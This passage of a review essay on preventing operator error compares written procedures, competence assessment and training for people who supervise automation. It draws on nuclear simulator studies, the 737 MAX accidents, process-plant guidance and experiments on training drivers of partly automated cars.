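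The study ranks the formats but cannot show how much any of them helped, because no group flew without instructions. The landing counts are clear enough, but the paper states that format and landing were not associated, beside a test result that shows they were (p = 0.003). The participants' backgrounds are also unclear. The paper describes them as university employees and students, while Hammann, Krause and Feldhütter (2020), in *Dataset of evidence based instruction forms for human error reduction*, call them firefighters and students.

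### What nuclear crews still had to work out

In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested whether an operator with good enough procedures only has to read and follow them. They studied real crews from two nuclear plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant, most with four or five members, faced two emergencies in a training simulator, which gave 38 cases. All had detailed emergency procedures stating which readings to check, how to interpret them and what to do. The researchers videotaped the crews and looked for anything useful they did that was not in the procedures.

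In one emergency scenario, reactor cooling water leaked into a connected low-pressure system. Crews at one plant had to find and isolate the leak without explicit steps. The other plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but the steps crews were following did not always lead them to that procedure, and it did not cover a further leak into another system. Most crews searched for the leaks anyway, using plant diagrams and alarm printouts. They also had to keep working through the procedures to cool the reactor, and doing both was among the hardest parts of the scenario. Some crews noticed that the steps were leading them in a loop and found another route.

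In the other emergency, the reactor lost the water supply that carries heat away from it, and a relief valve on the pressuriser leaked. The procedures did not help crews identify the leaking valve. Crews could also easily have attributed the leak's symptoms to their own efforts to restore cooling, which would have changed the same readings. Most crews still found the leak.

In one version of this emergency, operators who had restored the water supply then had to return to an earlier procedure, some of whose steps would have cut it off again. Most crews noticed this and skipped those steps. The procedure writers had foreseen the conflict and, in a background document, left it to the operators' judgement.

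The other version included a caution that allowed the crew to start a safety system by hand if plant conditions "degraded". Most crews did not realise they had this choice, and the majority let conditions worsen until they met a criterion with more explicit guidance. This supports HSE's advice to give quantitative limits, because a vague permission did little for crews who were used to exact instructions.

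In every scenario at least one crew, or roughly one in ten, had difficulty identifying the source of the problem and dealing with it. Roth and colleagues concluded that emergency procedures had greatly reduced the need for operators to diagnose and plan for themselves, but had not eliminated it. The claim that some need remains is well supported, but the study cannot measure how much the procedures reduced it, because no crew worked without them. The researchers also chose demanding scenarios on purpose, so the results do not show how often procedures fall short in real emergencies.

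### When the operator does not recognise that a procedure applies

The nuclear crews knew they were in an emergency and had the right set of procedures open, whereas two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crews had to identify one problem among several. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, when a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, one sensor gave a falsely high reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

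If the stabiliser moves by itself, pilots follow the runaway stabiliser procedure. They hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot, set two switches to "cutout" and adjust the stabiliser by hand. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would readily recognise unwanted stabiliser movement, act against it immediately and follow the procedure if the movement continued.

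Boeing checked this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the false sensor reading behind it. The test pilots felt the control column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. The airline crews had the same cues, but the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The NTSB found that Boeing had not analysed or tested how this combination would affect the pilots' choice of procedure.

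The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. After several automatic movements, those pilots noticed what was happening, and the captain used the cutout switches. When he switched the system back on, the problem returned, so he cut it out again. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and flew on to their destination. On the next flight, the pilots used the electric trim switches to counter the automatic movements more than 20 times in six minutes, but they did not fully counter the last few. The movements came in bursts of up to about ten seconds and paused whenever the pilots trimmed back. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement, but an intermittent one may have looked less like a runaway.

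The Ethiopian crew did find the relevant step. They discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them, but the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that about half a minute before impact the switches were no longer in cutout, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. Failure to recognise the procedure therefore only partly explains this crash. The crash happened even though the US Federal Aviation Administration had ordered a clearer version of the procedure four months earlier. The revision described the signs of a false sensor reading and stressed that the switches must stay in cutout. The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports, which do not explain why the switches went back on.

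The NTSB compared these accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. French investigators found that a succession of failure messages on that flight did not help the crew connect the blocked airspeed probes with the procedure for that fault. The NTSB recommended design standards for systems that show pilots more clearly which failure to deal with first.

Process plants have a simpler version of the same problem. In one of Embrey and Marshall's examples, several control room staff did not know how to open the alarm response manuals in their control system. The first sign of a leaking tank seal at that plant was a low-priority alarm, which operators might be slow to notice among many others.

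### Gaps, outdated steps and steps that nobody follows

Companies often respond to an accident by writing another procedure. HSE objects that this guards only against a repeat of that accident and does not address the underlying causes. NOPSEMA warns that too much detail can discourage people from using a procedure, while too little can lead to error. It suggests detailed steps for rare or complex tasks, regardless of who does them, and shorter versions of routine procedures for experienced staff.

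A wrong procedure can be more dangerous than a missing one, because conscientious people will follow it. The owners of the Piper Alpha oil platform significantly changed the platform without revising its evacuation procedures. During the fire in 1988, the workers who followed the procedure for where to gather could not reach the lifeboats, according to NOPSEMA.

Most faulty procedures cause harm gradually. Embrey and Marshall write that people with little practical experience of running a plant often write the procedures, and produce long lists of steps that bear little relation to the work. Operators stop trusting these procedures and use their own untested methods, which vary from shift to shift. HSE and NOPSEMA agree that the remedy is to involve the people who do the task. Embrey and Marshall quote operators who liked being involved, but give no figures on whether it reduced errors.

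When operators do not follow a procedure, the procedure may be the reason. HSE's list of common reasons includes instructions that are incorrect, hard to use or not at hand, as well as easier ways of doing the job, pressure from colleagues or managers, and failure to understand the risk. Reprimanding an operator does not correct a faulty instruction. NOPSEMA advises against automatic discipline and recommends first finding out whether the departure was deliberate and, if so, why it seemed necessary. When a company says its operators follow the procedures, HSE suggests asking how it knows.

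Such failures are common in accident records. NOPSEMA identified procedure failures in almost 30 per cent of the accidents and dangerous occurrences that offshore operators reported to it. HSE cites a study of American refineries in which procedures were the most frequent human-factors root cause, at 22 per cent of all incidents. Neither figure separates missing, incorrect and ignored procedures, and accident records cannot show how many accidents procedures prevented. HSE concludes that a company should rely on a procedure only after reasonable attempts to remove or reduce the hazard, and only if it can be sure that people will comply.

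### Rules as limits and rules as resources

How strictly operators should follow procedures has long been disputed. Andrew Hale and David Borys reviewed the research on workplace safety rules in *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013) and distinguished two views. In the first, experts devise rules in advance to limit workers' choices, and managers should suppress violations as bad behaviour. In the second, rules are resources that experienced workers develop and adapt to the situation, and much of their competence lies in adapting them well.

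The case for limiting how far operators can adapt a procedure is that its writer has time to think and can consult people who know parts of the system the operator never sees. Colleagues also need to predict what the operator will do. A local adaptation can seem sensible to everyone who uses it and still remove a protection, as happened when the captain of the John S. McCain chose the backup steering mode. The surgical trial also supports limits, since skilled teams working from memory missed nearly a quarter of the lifesaving steps.

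The case for treating procedures as resources is that their writers cannot foresee everything. The workers on Piper Alpha needed to depart from their instructions, and most of the nuclear crews were right to skip the steps that would have cut off their water supply. An employer who punishes every departure may also never learn which rules do not work.

Hale and Borys wanted to combine the two by having workers and supervisors regularly review the rules together. NOPSEMA proposes something similar for individual jobs, where a worker who thinks a step is wrong asks for a deviation and an expert on site quickly approves or rejects it before the job continues. This suits maintenance but is much less useful to a flight crew with six minutes to act, who have to decide for themselves whether the rule fits.

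Crews that decide for themselves whether to follow a step may decide wrongly. In Roth and colleagues' study, some crews rightly left out steps that would have started a safety system they did not need. Two other crews also decided against starting it, but they were wrong, because the relief valve was leaking. They had at first attributed the changed readings to their own cooling of the reactor.

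## How training and assessment prevent error and where they fail

Training can prepare an operator for faults that no written procedure covers. A reader can find a missing step in a procedure, but a gap in an operator's understanding stays hidden until an assessor or an accident exposes it. Many employers do not look for such gaps. *Competence Assessment and Major Accident Prevention* (Wright, Berman and Turner, 2003), a paper on research for HSE, reports that HSE's inspectors often found tables matching jobs to competences but seldom found methods for checking that people had those competences. Companies commonly assumed that anyone who had taken the course and spent some years in the job was competent.

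### The stages of a competence system

A competence system is an employer's routine for deciding what operators must be able to do, teaching it, and checking that they can still do it later. The employer analyses the task, sets a standard, trains and assesses operators, authorises them, and provides refresher training. The example is again the invented plant, with its Tank 4 alarm and an "inlet closed" light that shows only the command sent to the valve.

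The employer first identifies the tasks that could cause a major accident if done badly, and the errors that matter in each. *Using Human Factors risk analyses to develop risk-informed competence standards* (Hunter, Henderson and Embrey, 2017) gives an example from a jetty where ships unload liquefied natural gas. The procedure required operators to raise the pressure of the nitrogen flowing across the joints of the four unloading arms from 0.2 to 0.4 bar. The extra flow removes moisture, which could otherwise freeze when the cold gas arrives, jam a joint and, in the worst case, damage the arm and release gas. Several operators had stopped doing this because it took time and, since some nitrogen was already flowing, they thought the small increase was optional.

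The written step was clear and correct, so rewording it would have achieved little. The operators needed to know the reason for it, which a general course on unloading ships might never have covered. A review team found this gap by going through the task step by step, and Hunter and colleagues recommend using such reviews to decide what training must cover. At the invented plant, a review would show that operators need to know the light can be on while the valve is open.

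A standard states what the operator must do, under what conditions and how well. "Understands the Tank 4 alarm" is too vague, because two assessors could disagree about whether an operator meets it. A usable standard might require the operator, in three different simulated faults, to stop the pump, discover that liquid is still flowing and get the hand valve closed within ten minutes. The limit is ten minutes because the tank overflows after 20. Wright and colleagues give a similar example for emergency response, in which operators must carry out the procedure successfully in three accident scenarios from the company's safety case.

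The training then has to fit the standard. Classroom teaching is enough to explain what the light shows. Working beside an experienced colleague teaches the normal running of the plant, but a trainee could do that for a year without hearing the alarm. HSE wants on-the-job training to be structured and, in safety-critical work, combined with classroom teaching or simulation where appropriate. A trainee on Tank 4 would need a simulator, or at least a rehearsal at the real panel.

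Wright and colleagues surveyed hazardous industries and found that assessment most often meant a supervisor or trainer watching the person work. Some companies gave the observer a description of the task, a list of questions and the number of correct performances to look for. Others relied on the informal opinion of workmates, which Wright and colleagues considered poor practice. Even a careful observer sees only what happens during the observation, so assessors of pilots, submarine commanders and offshore managers use simulators and exercises to test how they handle emergencies. The assessment also has to include the relevant task, which the qualification for the John S. McCain's crew did not.

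Authorisation sets what an operator may do alone, and it can be partial. An operator who can run Tank 4 normally but has not yet passed the simulated faults could work the panel with a qualified colleague present. Hunter and colleagues find that many sites instead sign people off once they have done a task a set number of times. That count records exposure but is weak evidence of understanding, because someone who has filled Tank 4 fifty times without a fault has never had to question whether the light was correct.

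Finally, the employer has to check that competence lasts. HSE's inspectors found a widespread view that training is a one-off event. Wright and colleagues suggest basing the time between reassessments on the risk and how fast the skill is likely to fade. New equipment is a good reason to reassess people early.

### Reciting an answer and understanding it

Operators at Esso's Longford gas plant had been trained and tested on the danger that led to the explosion there. According to Wright and colleagues, a loss of oil circulation let part of the plant become so cold that its metal turned brittle, and a heat exchanger ruptured on restart. Operators who gave a wrong answer in training received further coaching. The trainer then asked whether they now understood, and ticked the item off if they said yes. Operators told the inquiry that it took courage to say no.

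The operators also gave some correct answers without understanding them. Their assessors had tested whether they could repeat the training manual, and they knew from it that a certain valve acted to prevent "thermal damage", but they did not know what thermal damage was.

An assessor could make the same mistake with the "inlet closed" light. The questions below are all about that light, and only the first can be answered from memory alone.

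| Question | Good answer | What the answer demonstrates |
|---|---|---|
| What does the "inlet closed" light mean? | The system has sent a close signal. | The operator remembers the wording |
| The light is on and the flow meter shows flow. Is the valve shut? | Probably not. The light can't tell me. | The operator can apply the wording to a conflict between two indicators |
| How could the light come on with the valve open? | The valve could have jammed after the signal went out. | The operator has a mental model of the equipment behind the light |
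| The light is on and the meter reads 0, but the level is rising. What now? | The meter may be faulty, or liquid may be coming in another way. I'd keep the pump off and send someone to look. | The operator can reason about a case that the procedure does not cover |

Even a good question tests only memory once operators have shared the answer, so assessors need to vary the readings and the fault. They also need to test operators without asking questions, because asking about the flow meter reminds the operator that it is there. In a simulator, the assessor can leave the light on and the liquid flowing, say nothing, and see whether the operator checks the meter.

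### Why reliable automation may need more training

Operators who control a process by hand practise on every shift and see the result of each adjustment. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation takes this practice away. Physical skills decline without use, and in her view people also recall knowledge more slowly when they use it less often. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore be a beginner again when they have to take over. The takeover is also likely to be difficult, because something has usually gone wrong with the process. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

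The better the automation works, therefore, the less the operator learns from the job. Bainbridge, quoted by Wright and colleagues, concluded that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operators training". She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator where that was impractical. She also recognised that nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators need general strategies as well as rehearsed responses.

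The reasoning convincingly establishes that an operator who is to remain the fallback must get practice somehow. It does not establish that training can fully replace practice on the job, or that keeping the operator as the fallback is worth the training it requires.

Evidence from airline pilots supports part of the argument. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (2014), NASA Ames research psychologist Steve Casner and colleagues found that pilots who used automation kept their instrument scanning and aircraft control skills reasonably well. The cognitive skills needed for manual flight were more vulnerable, and retaining them seemed to depend on how actively pilots supervised the automation. If that is right, Bainbridge was too pessimistic about manual control skills but had reason to worry about cognitive skills, which are most of what supervising automation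 requires.

A plant cannot work out from these results how often to retrain its operators. Pilots still fly by hand for part of many flights, whereas a control room operator may go years without dealing with a particular fault. Skill at diagnosing process faults may also fade at a different rate from flying skill. A plant could measure that rate by giving operators unannounced simulator tests at different intervals after training, then schedule refreshers before the pass rate drops too far.

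### What trained drivers knew and what they did

Training is easier to study in partly automated cars, because researchers can recruit ordinary drivers and teach them in an hour. *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2020) gives more detail on the dashboard test that IIHS reported in 2019. Eighty people watched videos filmed from the driver's viewpoint, which showed the instrument display of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class, and answered questions about what the car had been doing. Half had received an orientation to the display beforehand.

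The orientation made people better at recognising that lane centering was temporarily inactive and at understanding why. It did not help them read the status of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead. They were no better at recognising that it had changed the car's speed or at telling whether it had detected a vehicle in front. A simpler display layout did not help with this either.

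Mueller and colleagues conclude that basic training helps people detect messages that may require them to act, but not information that is always on display. This is plausible, though the two features differ in other ways too. Unlike drivers, the participants did not have to steer, and they knew that questions were coming.

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding*, also tested how drivers applied what they knew. In each of two experiments, 60 drivers took a knowledge test, had training, took the test again and then drove a simulator. The training covered adaptive cruise control, lane keeping assistance, and partial automation that combined cruise control with lane centering. In the simulator, drivers had to switch a feature off when they judged that conditions had gone beyond its limits, for example in fog or where the lane markings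 had faded.

The first experiment compared three kinds of content, with 20 drivers in each group. All the drivers watched a video about the features and their limits. For one group, the video also warned about distraction and trusting the car too much. Another group received the correct answers after the first test and discussed their mistakes with the experimenter.

Average knowledge rose in every group and for every feature, though one of the nine increases was not statistically significant. The group with feedback improved most, especially on cruise control, where its score rose from 62 to 91 per cent, compared with 70 to 82 per cent for drivers who had only the basic video. But the second test repeated the questions whose answers the feedback group had just seen, so part of its advantage may reflect remembered answers rather than understanding, as at Longford.

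Better scores did not lead to better decisions. All three groups made the right choice in 68 to 72 per cent of the simulated situations, with no significant difference between them. But the group that heard the warnings kept a steadier position in the lane, which suggests more careful driving.

In the second experiment, half the drivers trained with a video and half in a real car on a one-mile test track. Within each half, some only watched a demonstration and others practised. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, training in the car raised knowledge more than the video did. Again, neither the setting nor the practice significantly affected decisions. The table combines the drivers who watched with those who practised, giving 30 in each column.

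| Situation in the simulator | Right decision after video training | Right decision after training in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp curve, cruise control | 19 | 18 |
| Sharp curve, partial automation | 23 | 29 |
| Construction zone, partial automation | 17 | 18 |
| Rain, partial automation | 24 | 21 |
| Dark tunnel, cruise control | 24 | 17 |
| Heavy traffic, cruise control | 27 | 27 |
| Faded lane markings, lane keeping | 25 | 24 |
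| Fog, lane keeping | 27 | 22 |
| Vehicle ahead hiding a lane marking, lane keeping | 4 | 6 |

The track had a sharp curve and a mock construction zone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training in the car may have helped in similar situations, while the video prepared drivers for more varied ones. They call this inconclusive, and the counts give it little support. Drivers trained in the car did better than the others on the curve with partial automation, but not with cruise control.

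Every driver in these experiments had some training, so the results cannot show whether training improves decisions compared with none. No kind of training clearly beat another, but with 15 to 20 drivers in a group, the experiments could easily have missed a modest difference. It is discouraging that drivers still got about three in ten decisions wrong after up to an hour and a half of instruction immediately before the drive.

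### Why knowledge may not become action

A written test question points out the condition that an operator would have to notice at work. "Does lane keeping work when the markings are hidden?" mentions the hidden markings, whereas on the road the driver has to notice that the van in front has just covered a line. Only 10 of 60 drivers responded correctly in that situation. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, 98 per cent of decisions were right in heavy traffic, which is hard to overlook, but only 48 per cent were right where the markings had faded and 43 per cent in a dark tunnel.

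Drivers may also notice the condition, remember the rule and decide that it does not matter this time. In all of the first experiment and most of the second, the features kept working normally beyond their stated limits. A few drivers said afterwards that they had left a feature on because they saw nothing wrong with it. The jetty operators had reasoned similarly about the nitrogen. Each time nothing goes wrong, operators have a little more reason to doubt the instructor's warning, which is the only evidence of the risk for those who have never seen the failure.

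Operators can also know what to do but fail to do it in time. The drivers in the second experiment had 28 collisions in 540 trials. In heavy traffic, some switched off the cruise control too late to brake. One driver correctly switched off lane keeping, then lost control of the car.

Training can also make people intervene when they don't need to. The first experiment included a motorway curve that the partial automation could handle, and only 58 per cent of drivers correctly left the automation on. A course that taught drivers to switch it off whenever they had doubts would raise their scores in the tunnel but lower them on this curve. An assessment that contained only faults would reward that habit. In a plant, the equivalent error is shutting down a process that is running normally, which can be expensive and sometimes dangerous.

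### What kind of practice might close the gap

Hands-on practice does not necessarily help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, drivers who practised in the car made no better decisions than those who watched from the passenger seat. Among drivers who responded correctly to a limit of the cruise control, those who had practised took longer, averaging 9.8 seconds against 5.6. Their practice was short and predictable. They drove three laps, one for each feature, and met the same curve and construction zone every time.

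This problem is more serious in airlines. Pilots rehearse emergencies regularly, but regulators require fairly standard scenarios for the checks, so pilots often know what is coming. Phys.org's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) covers a 2013 study in which Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested the effect in a high-fidelity Boeing 747 simulator. Pilots responded well to emergencies presented the way they had trained for them, but much less consistently to unexpected ones. Like "thermal damage", this kind of skill is a correct response tied to a familiar cue.

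Standard scenarios let examiners compare pilots fairly, and pilots know what the airline expects. Airlines may do better to keep some of these scenarios and add surprises. In later simulator studies, pilots coped better with unexpected situations after less predictable and more varied training.

Another possible improvement is to end training when the trainee reaches a standard, however long that takes. Gallagher, Hart and colleagues (2020), in *Proficiency based progression simulation training significantly reduces utility strikes*, tried this in Dublin with workers who locate and dig up buried cables and pipes, a job in which hitting a live cable can kill. The researchers broke the job into steps, listed the errors that could endanger someone, and set the pass mark by measuring how well two expert workers did. Trainees had to score 90 per cent on each of three online courses before working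 on a practice site with buried services, and they trained until they met the experts' standard.

Twelve workers took part in the randomised trial. The researchers matched them in pairs by experience and assigned one of each pair to the new training and the other to the company's usual training. Each worker then did three real jobs on video, and assessors counted the errors without knowing which training the worker had received. The workers with the new training averaged 17.2 critical errors, a third fewer than the 25.8 in the other group. They also completed 8 per cent more of the steps, but that difference was not statistically significant.

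This is encouraging because the trial measured what people did on real jobs, but each group had only six workers. The statistical analysis appears to treat each worker's three jobs as unrelated, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The same checklists shaped both the new training and the scoring, so the trained group had in effect been prepared for the assessment. And because the new training combined online courses, a practice site and a pass mark, the trial can't isolate the effect of the pass mark.

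The company then trained all 44 of its workers in this category, and Gallagher and colleagues compared the rate at which crews hit buried services before and after. There were 1.64 strikes per 10,000 hours worked in 2016, 3.33 in 2017 and 1.28 in 2018, the year of the training. The fall from 2017 was statistically significant, but the difference from 2016 was not. Since 2017 was an unusually bad year, the rate might well have fallen without the training. Most of the workers also began the training after June 2018. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that they underestimated the benefit, but something else could equally have caused part of the fall. Several of the researchers worked for the company, which is a reason to want an independent repeat.

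These workers had to interpret a cable detector, but they were digging, not supervising automation. Combining the two ideas for Tank 4 would mean simulator sessions in which the instructor does not announce the fault. The valve would stick in some sessions, a gauge would fail in others, and in a few nothing would be wrong and the operator should leave the system alone. The operator would get feedback after each session and continue until they met the standard. None of these studies tested that combination on people who supervise automation, but it addresses the known reasons for failure. An employer who adopts it should measure whether operators act differently afterwards, not whether they score better on a questionnaire.

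### How examiners would judge a supervisor

Licensing authorities will need a standard of this kind for drivers of Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in certain conditions and let the driver look away until the car requests a takeover. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, recruited eight professional assessors from the Dutch licensing authority who train driving examiners. Each sat at a dummy steering wheel in the back of a car, behind a partition, while a hidden professional driver imitated an automated system in real traffic jams. The assessors pressed buttons to hand over or take back control and thought aloud.

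From these commentaries, the researchers drew up four things for an examiner to look for:

- When the car requests a takeover, the candidate checks the mirrors, blind spots and road ahead before steering or braking.
- The candidate looks for the reason for the request.
- The candidate takes over without a request when the car is disrupting other traffic, for example by leaving a very large gap.
- After each change of control, the candidate confirms whether the car or the driver is now in charge.

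The John S. McCain's helmsman and lee helmsman needed the sort of test that has operators check who is in charge. Looking for the reason behind a request is harder to score. The experimenters issued some requests at random, and several assessors were puzzled because they could see no cause. An examiner would have to give credit for a sensible search that finds nothing.

The criteria describe what experts consider good supervision, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues present them as a starting point. A language model identified the themes in the transcripts and selected the quotations. Other models produced similar themes, but the researchers did not compare them with themes that human analysts had found independently. They also did not test whether drivers who meet the criteria drive more safely. The assessors' own behaviour is a poor guide to that of ordinary drivers, because the assessors mostly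 kept watching the road even though the experiment allowed them to look away, and one attributed his alertness to his profession.

The Dutch driving test lasts about 30 minutes and leaves time for only brief periods of automated driving. A candidate can stay alert that long with an examiner in the next seat, but lapses are more likely during long, monotonous drives. Bazilinskyy and colleagues therefore suggest addressing sustained attention mainly in driver training. An employer has more options than a licensing authority because its operators are at work every day. For example, it could present a harmless simulated fault several hours into an ordinary shift and record how long the operator takes to notice.

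## Experiments that compare written instructions with training

The surgical teams in the crisis checklist trial were already trained, and every driver in Zhang and colleagues' experiments took a course of some kind, so an employer can't use either study to decide whether to spend the next hour writing a card or teaching. Comparing the two requires an experiment in which some people get written material, others get practice or an explanation of how the system works, and everyone then faces the same task. Researchers have run several similar experiments on drivers of partly automated cars, usually with an owner's manual or a brochure as the written material.

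### Reading about the car

In *Should I take over?*, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2019) tested whether reading about a partly automated car helps people decide when to take over from it. They split 28 people into two groups and gave only one group information about the car's functions and limits, of the kind found in an owner's manual. Everyone then sat in a driving simulator and watched videos of the car driving itself through a city. They pressed a button on the steering wheel when they thought the car could no longer handle the situation.

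People given the information did not appear to decide correctly more often than those without it. This is surprising because the researchers had used the same information to determine which videos required a take-over. But with only 28 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Pradhan, Hungund and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Training Influence Use and Understanding of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, compared text with a diagram for teaching drivers how adaptive cruise control works. The diagram had a circle for each state of the system, such as on or off, and lines showing which control moved it from one state to another. Each of the 24 drivers studied this diagram, read simplified text from owner's manuals, or read about unrelated features. Knowledge of adaptive cruise control rose significantly in both groups that studied it, with no significant difference between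 their gains.

The drivers then spent about ten minutes in a simulator, where a recorded voice asked them six questions, such as whether cruise control was active. Such questions mostly test whether a driver can read a status indicator. Drivers who had read the manual text answered 85 per cent correctly, those who had studied the diagram 77 per cent, and those who had read about other features 71 per cent. The differences were not statistically significant, although Pradhan and colleagues state in their abstract that both trained groups were more aware of the system's state. They concede that their questions may have been too easy to reveal a deeper understanding.

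### Practice in a simulator or with a tutorial

Neither of these experiments included a group that learned by practising. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team at the University of Michigan, tested three kinds of training on 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping assistance. Twelve read extracts from owner's manuals, and another 12 studied a short illustrated summary on a tablet that stressed the systems' limits. The other 12 practised in a simulator, where they met eight situations that the systems might not handle, such as a motorcycle ahead or a lane closed with cones. Each kind of training took 30 minutes.

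Simulator practice did not raise quiz scores more than the manual did. Straight after training, the manual group's scores on true-or-false questions had risen by 28 percentage points, 17 more than the simulator group's. On multiple-choice questions, the illustrated summary group improved most, gaining 18 points more than the manual group's 49. Neither difference was still significant when the drivers repeated the quiz about a week later. A written quiz probably favours people who learned from written material, so these scores are a poor guide to what the simulator group could do in a car.

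The drivers also drove a real car for 30 to 40 minutes, mainly on highways. Those who had studied the summary switched on lane keeping 1.4 times as often as the manual group, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. The simulator group did not differ significantly from either. Zhang, Guo and colleagues interpret the extra use as safer and better informed, but they recorded only how often and for how long each feature was on, not whether drivers switched it on and off at the right moments. A driver who switches a feature on often might be managing the system well or might keep turning it off by accident.

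Two older comparisons favoured practice, according to the literature review in Zhang and colleagues' report. Koustanaï and colleagues (2012) gave some drivers a manual for a forward collision warning and others a manual plus simulator practice. The drivers who practised understood the system better, behaved more safely and reported a lower workload. Since they also had a manual, this is evidence that practice adds something to a manual, but the study didn't test whether practice alone could replace it. The task was not supervised automation, because a collision warning leaves all the driving to the driver.

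Forster and colleagues (2019) compared an owner's manual with an interactive tutorial. Both improved drivers' knowledge and performance, but the tutorial better prepared them for the change from Level 2, where they must watch the road, to Level 3, where they may look away. This advantage could matter because confusion about who is in charge is most dangerous at such a change. However, they measured performance with a subjective rating, which may not match the number of errors drivers make.

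### Watching someone else use the system

For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), Singer and Jenness recruited 90 drivers who had never used partial automation and taught them about Cadillac's Super Cruise. On certain highways, the system steers and controls speed, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road. Some drivers read a printed quick-start guide, some watched a video of about seven minutes, and the others sat in the passenger seat while a researcher demonstrated the system on a freeway.

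Each driver then used the system on a highway for about 35 minutes. Near the far end of the route, the system handed back control without advance notice. A light bar on the steering wheel flashed red, and the car beeped or vibrated the seat.

The drivers who had seen the demonstration rated their training as more useful than the others did. They also spent the most time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals, and were the least likely of the three groups to respond promptly when the car handed back control. Zhang and colleagues' review lists this experiment as one in which practice in the car improved performance. The original report does not support that description, since these drivers watched without practising and responded worse than the other groups.

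The demonstration may explain this. The researcher drove three miles in each direction with the system working, and explained its limits after returning to the car park. By then the passengers had watched the car steer itself for several miles, which is good evidence that the system works, and they were only told that it can fail. Singer and Jenness are cautious about what the differences between the formats imply for safety, and a slow response to one harmless handoff does not show that these drivers would crash more often.

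They found clearer effects from a difference in emphasis. Each format came in two versions that contained the same basic safety information. One called the system DriveAssist and stressed its limits, while the other called it AutonoDrive and stressed what it could do. The DriveAssist guide showed a driver with her hands in her lap near the wheel, and the AutonoDrive guide showed her smiling with her hands behind her head. Nearly all the drivers understood that they had to pay attention throughout, but those given the AutonoDrive version were more confident in the system and more willing to do distracting things while using it. The difference in what drivers expected of the car often persisted after they had driven it. A comparison between a manual and a course can therefore mislead if the instructor is more enthusiastic about the system than the manual's writer.

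### A tutor that speaks during the drive

*Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2020) compared giving drivers information in a brochure with giving them the same information while they drove. Half of the 38 participants read the brochure for ten minutes before driving a simulated car. The others drove it with a digital tutor. While the road was empty, the tutor explained each feature aloud and projected illustrations onto the windscreen. As the car approached a difficult situation, the tutor reminded the driver of the relevant limit, for example that the cameras worked poorly in fog. It never told the driver whether to take over, but afterwards it explained whether the decision had been right.

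Everyone drove ten scenarios in the first session. The automation could handle five of them and would crash in the other five unless the driver switched it off. After a short break, everyone drove eight more without the tutor, and 11 people from each group returned two weeks later for another eight.

The brochure group made 65 wrong decisions in the first session and the tutor group made 46. Neither group had the tutor in the later sessions. The brochure group then made 32 wrong decisions and the tutor group 26 in the second session, and 13 and 17 in the third. Neither of these later differences was significant. Even the first-session difference is less certain than the counts suggest, because it was on the border of significance (p = 0.050) in an analysis that allowed for each person making ten decisions.

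The tutor also changed the kind of error people made, by making them more cautious but no better at telling safe situations from unsafe ones. In the first session, the brochure group left the automation on when it was unsafe 27 times, against 13 for the tutor group, and the tutor group was less prone to this error over the whole experiment. But two weeks later, the tutor group switched the automation off unnecessarily 15 times, against 7 for the brochure group.

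The second session had four dangerous scenarios. Two of them, fog and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a large vehicle, resembled scenarios from the first session. Nobody had practised the other two, a broken-down car in the road and an emergency vehicle running a red light. In the familiar scenarios, the brochure group left the automation on 5 times and the tutor group once. In the new ones, the brochure group left it on 8 times and the tutor group 7. This is consistent with the tutor mainly preparing people for dangers they had rehearsed. However, the counts are very small, and Boelhouwer and colleagues give somewhat higher totals for this session elsewhere in the paper.

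The brochure group also learned from driving, because its members drove all ten scenarios in the first session and heard a crash if they wrongly trusted the automation. This trial and error may be why the tutor group's lead shrank. Boelhouwer and colleagues left out a knowledge test because, in their earlier work, good scores had not predicted how people used the automation. Zhang and colleagues found much the same with their trained drivers.

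### The results side by side

| Experiment | What the groups received | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2019 | Written information or nothing | Press a button when the car cannot cope | The information gave no apparent benefit |
| Pradhan and colleagues | Manual text, a diagram or unrelated text | Answer questions about cruise control and change its settings | No significant difference while driving |
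| Zhang, Guo and colleagues | Manual, illustrated summary or simulator practice | Take a quiz and drive a real car | Practice did not beat the manual; the summary group used the features more often |
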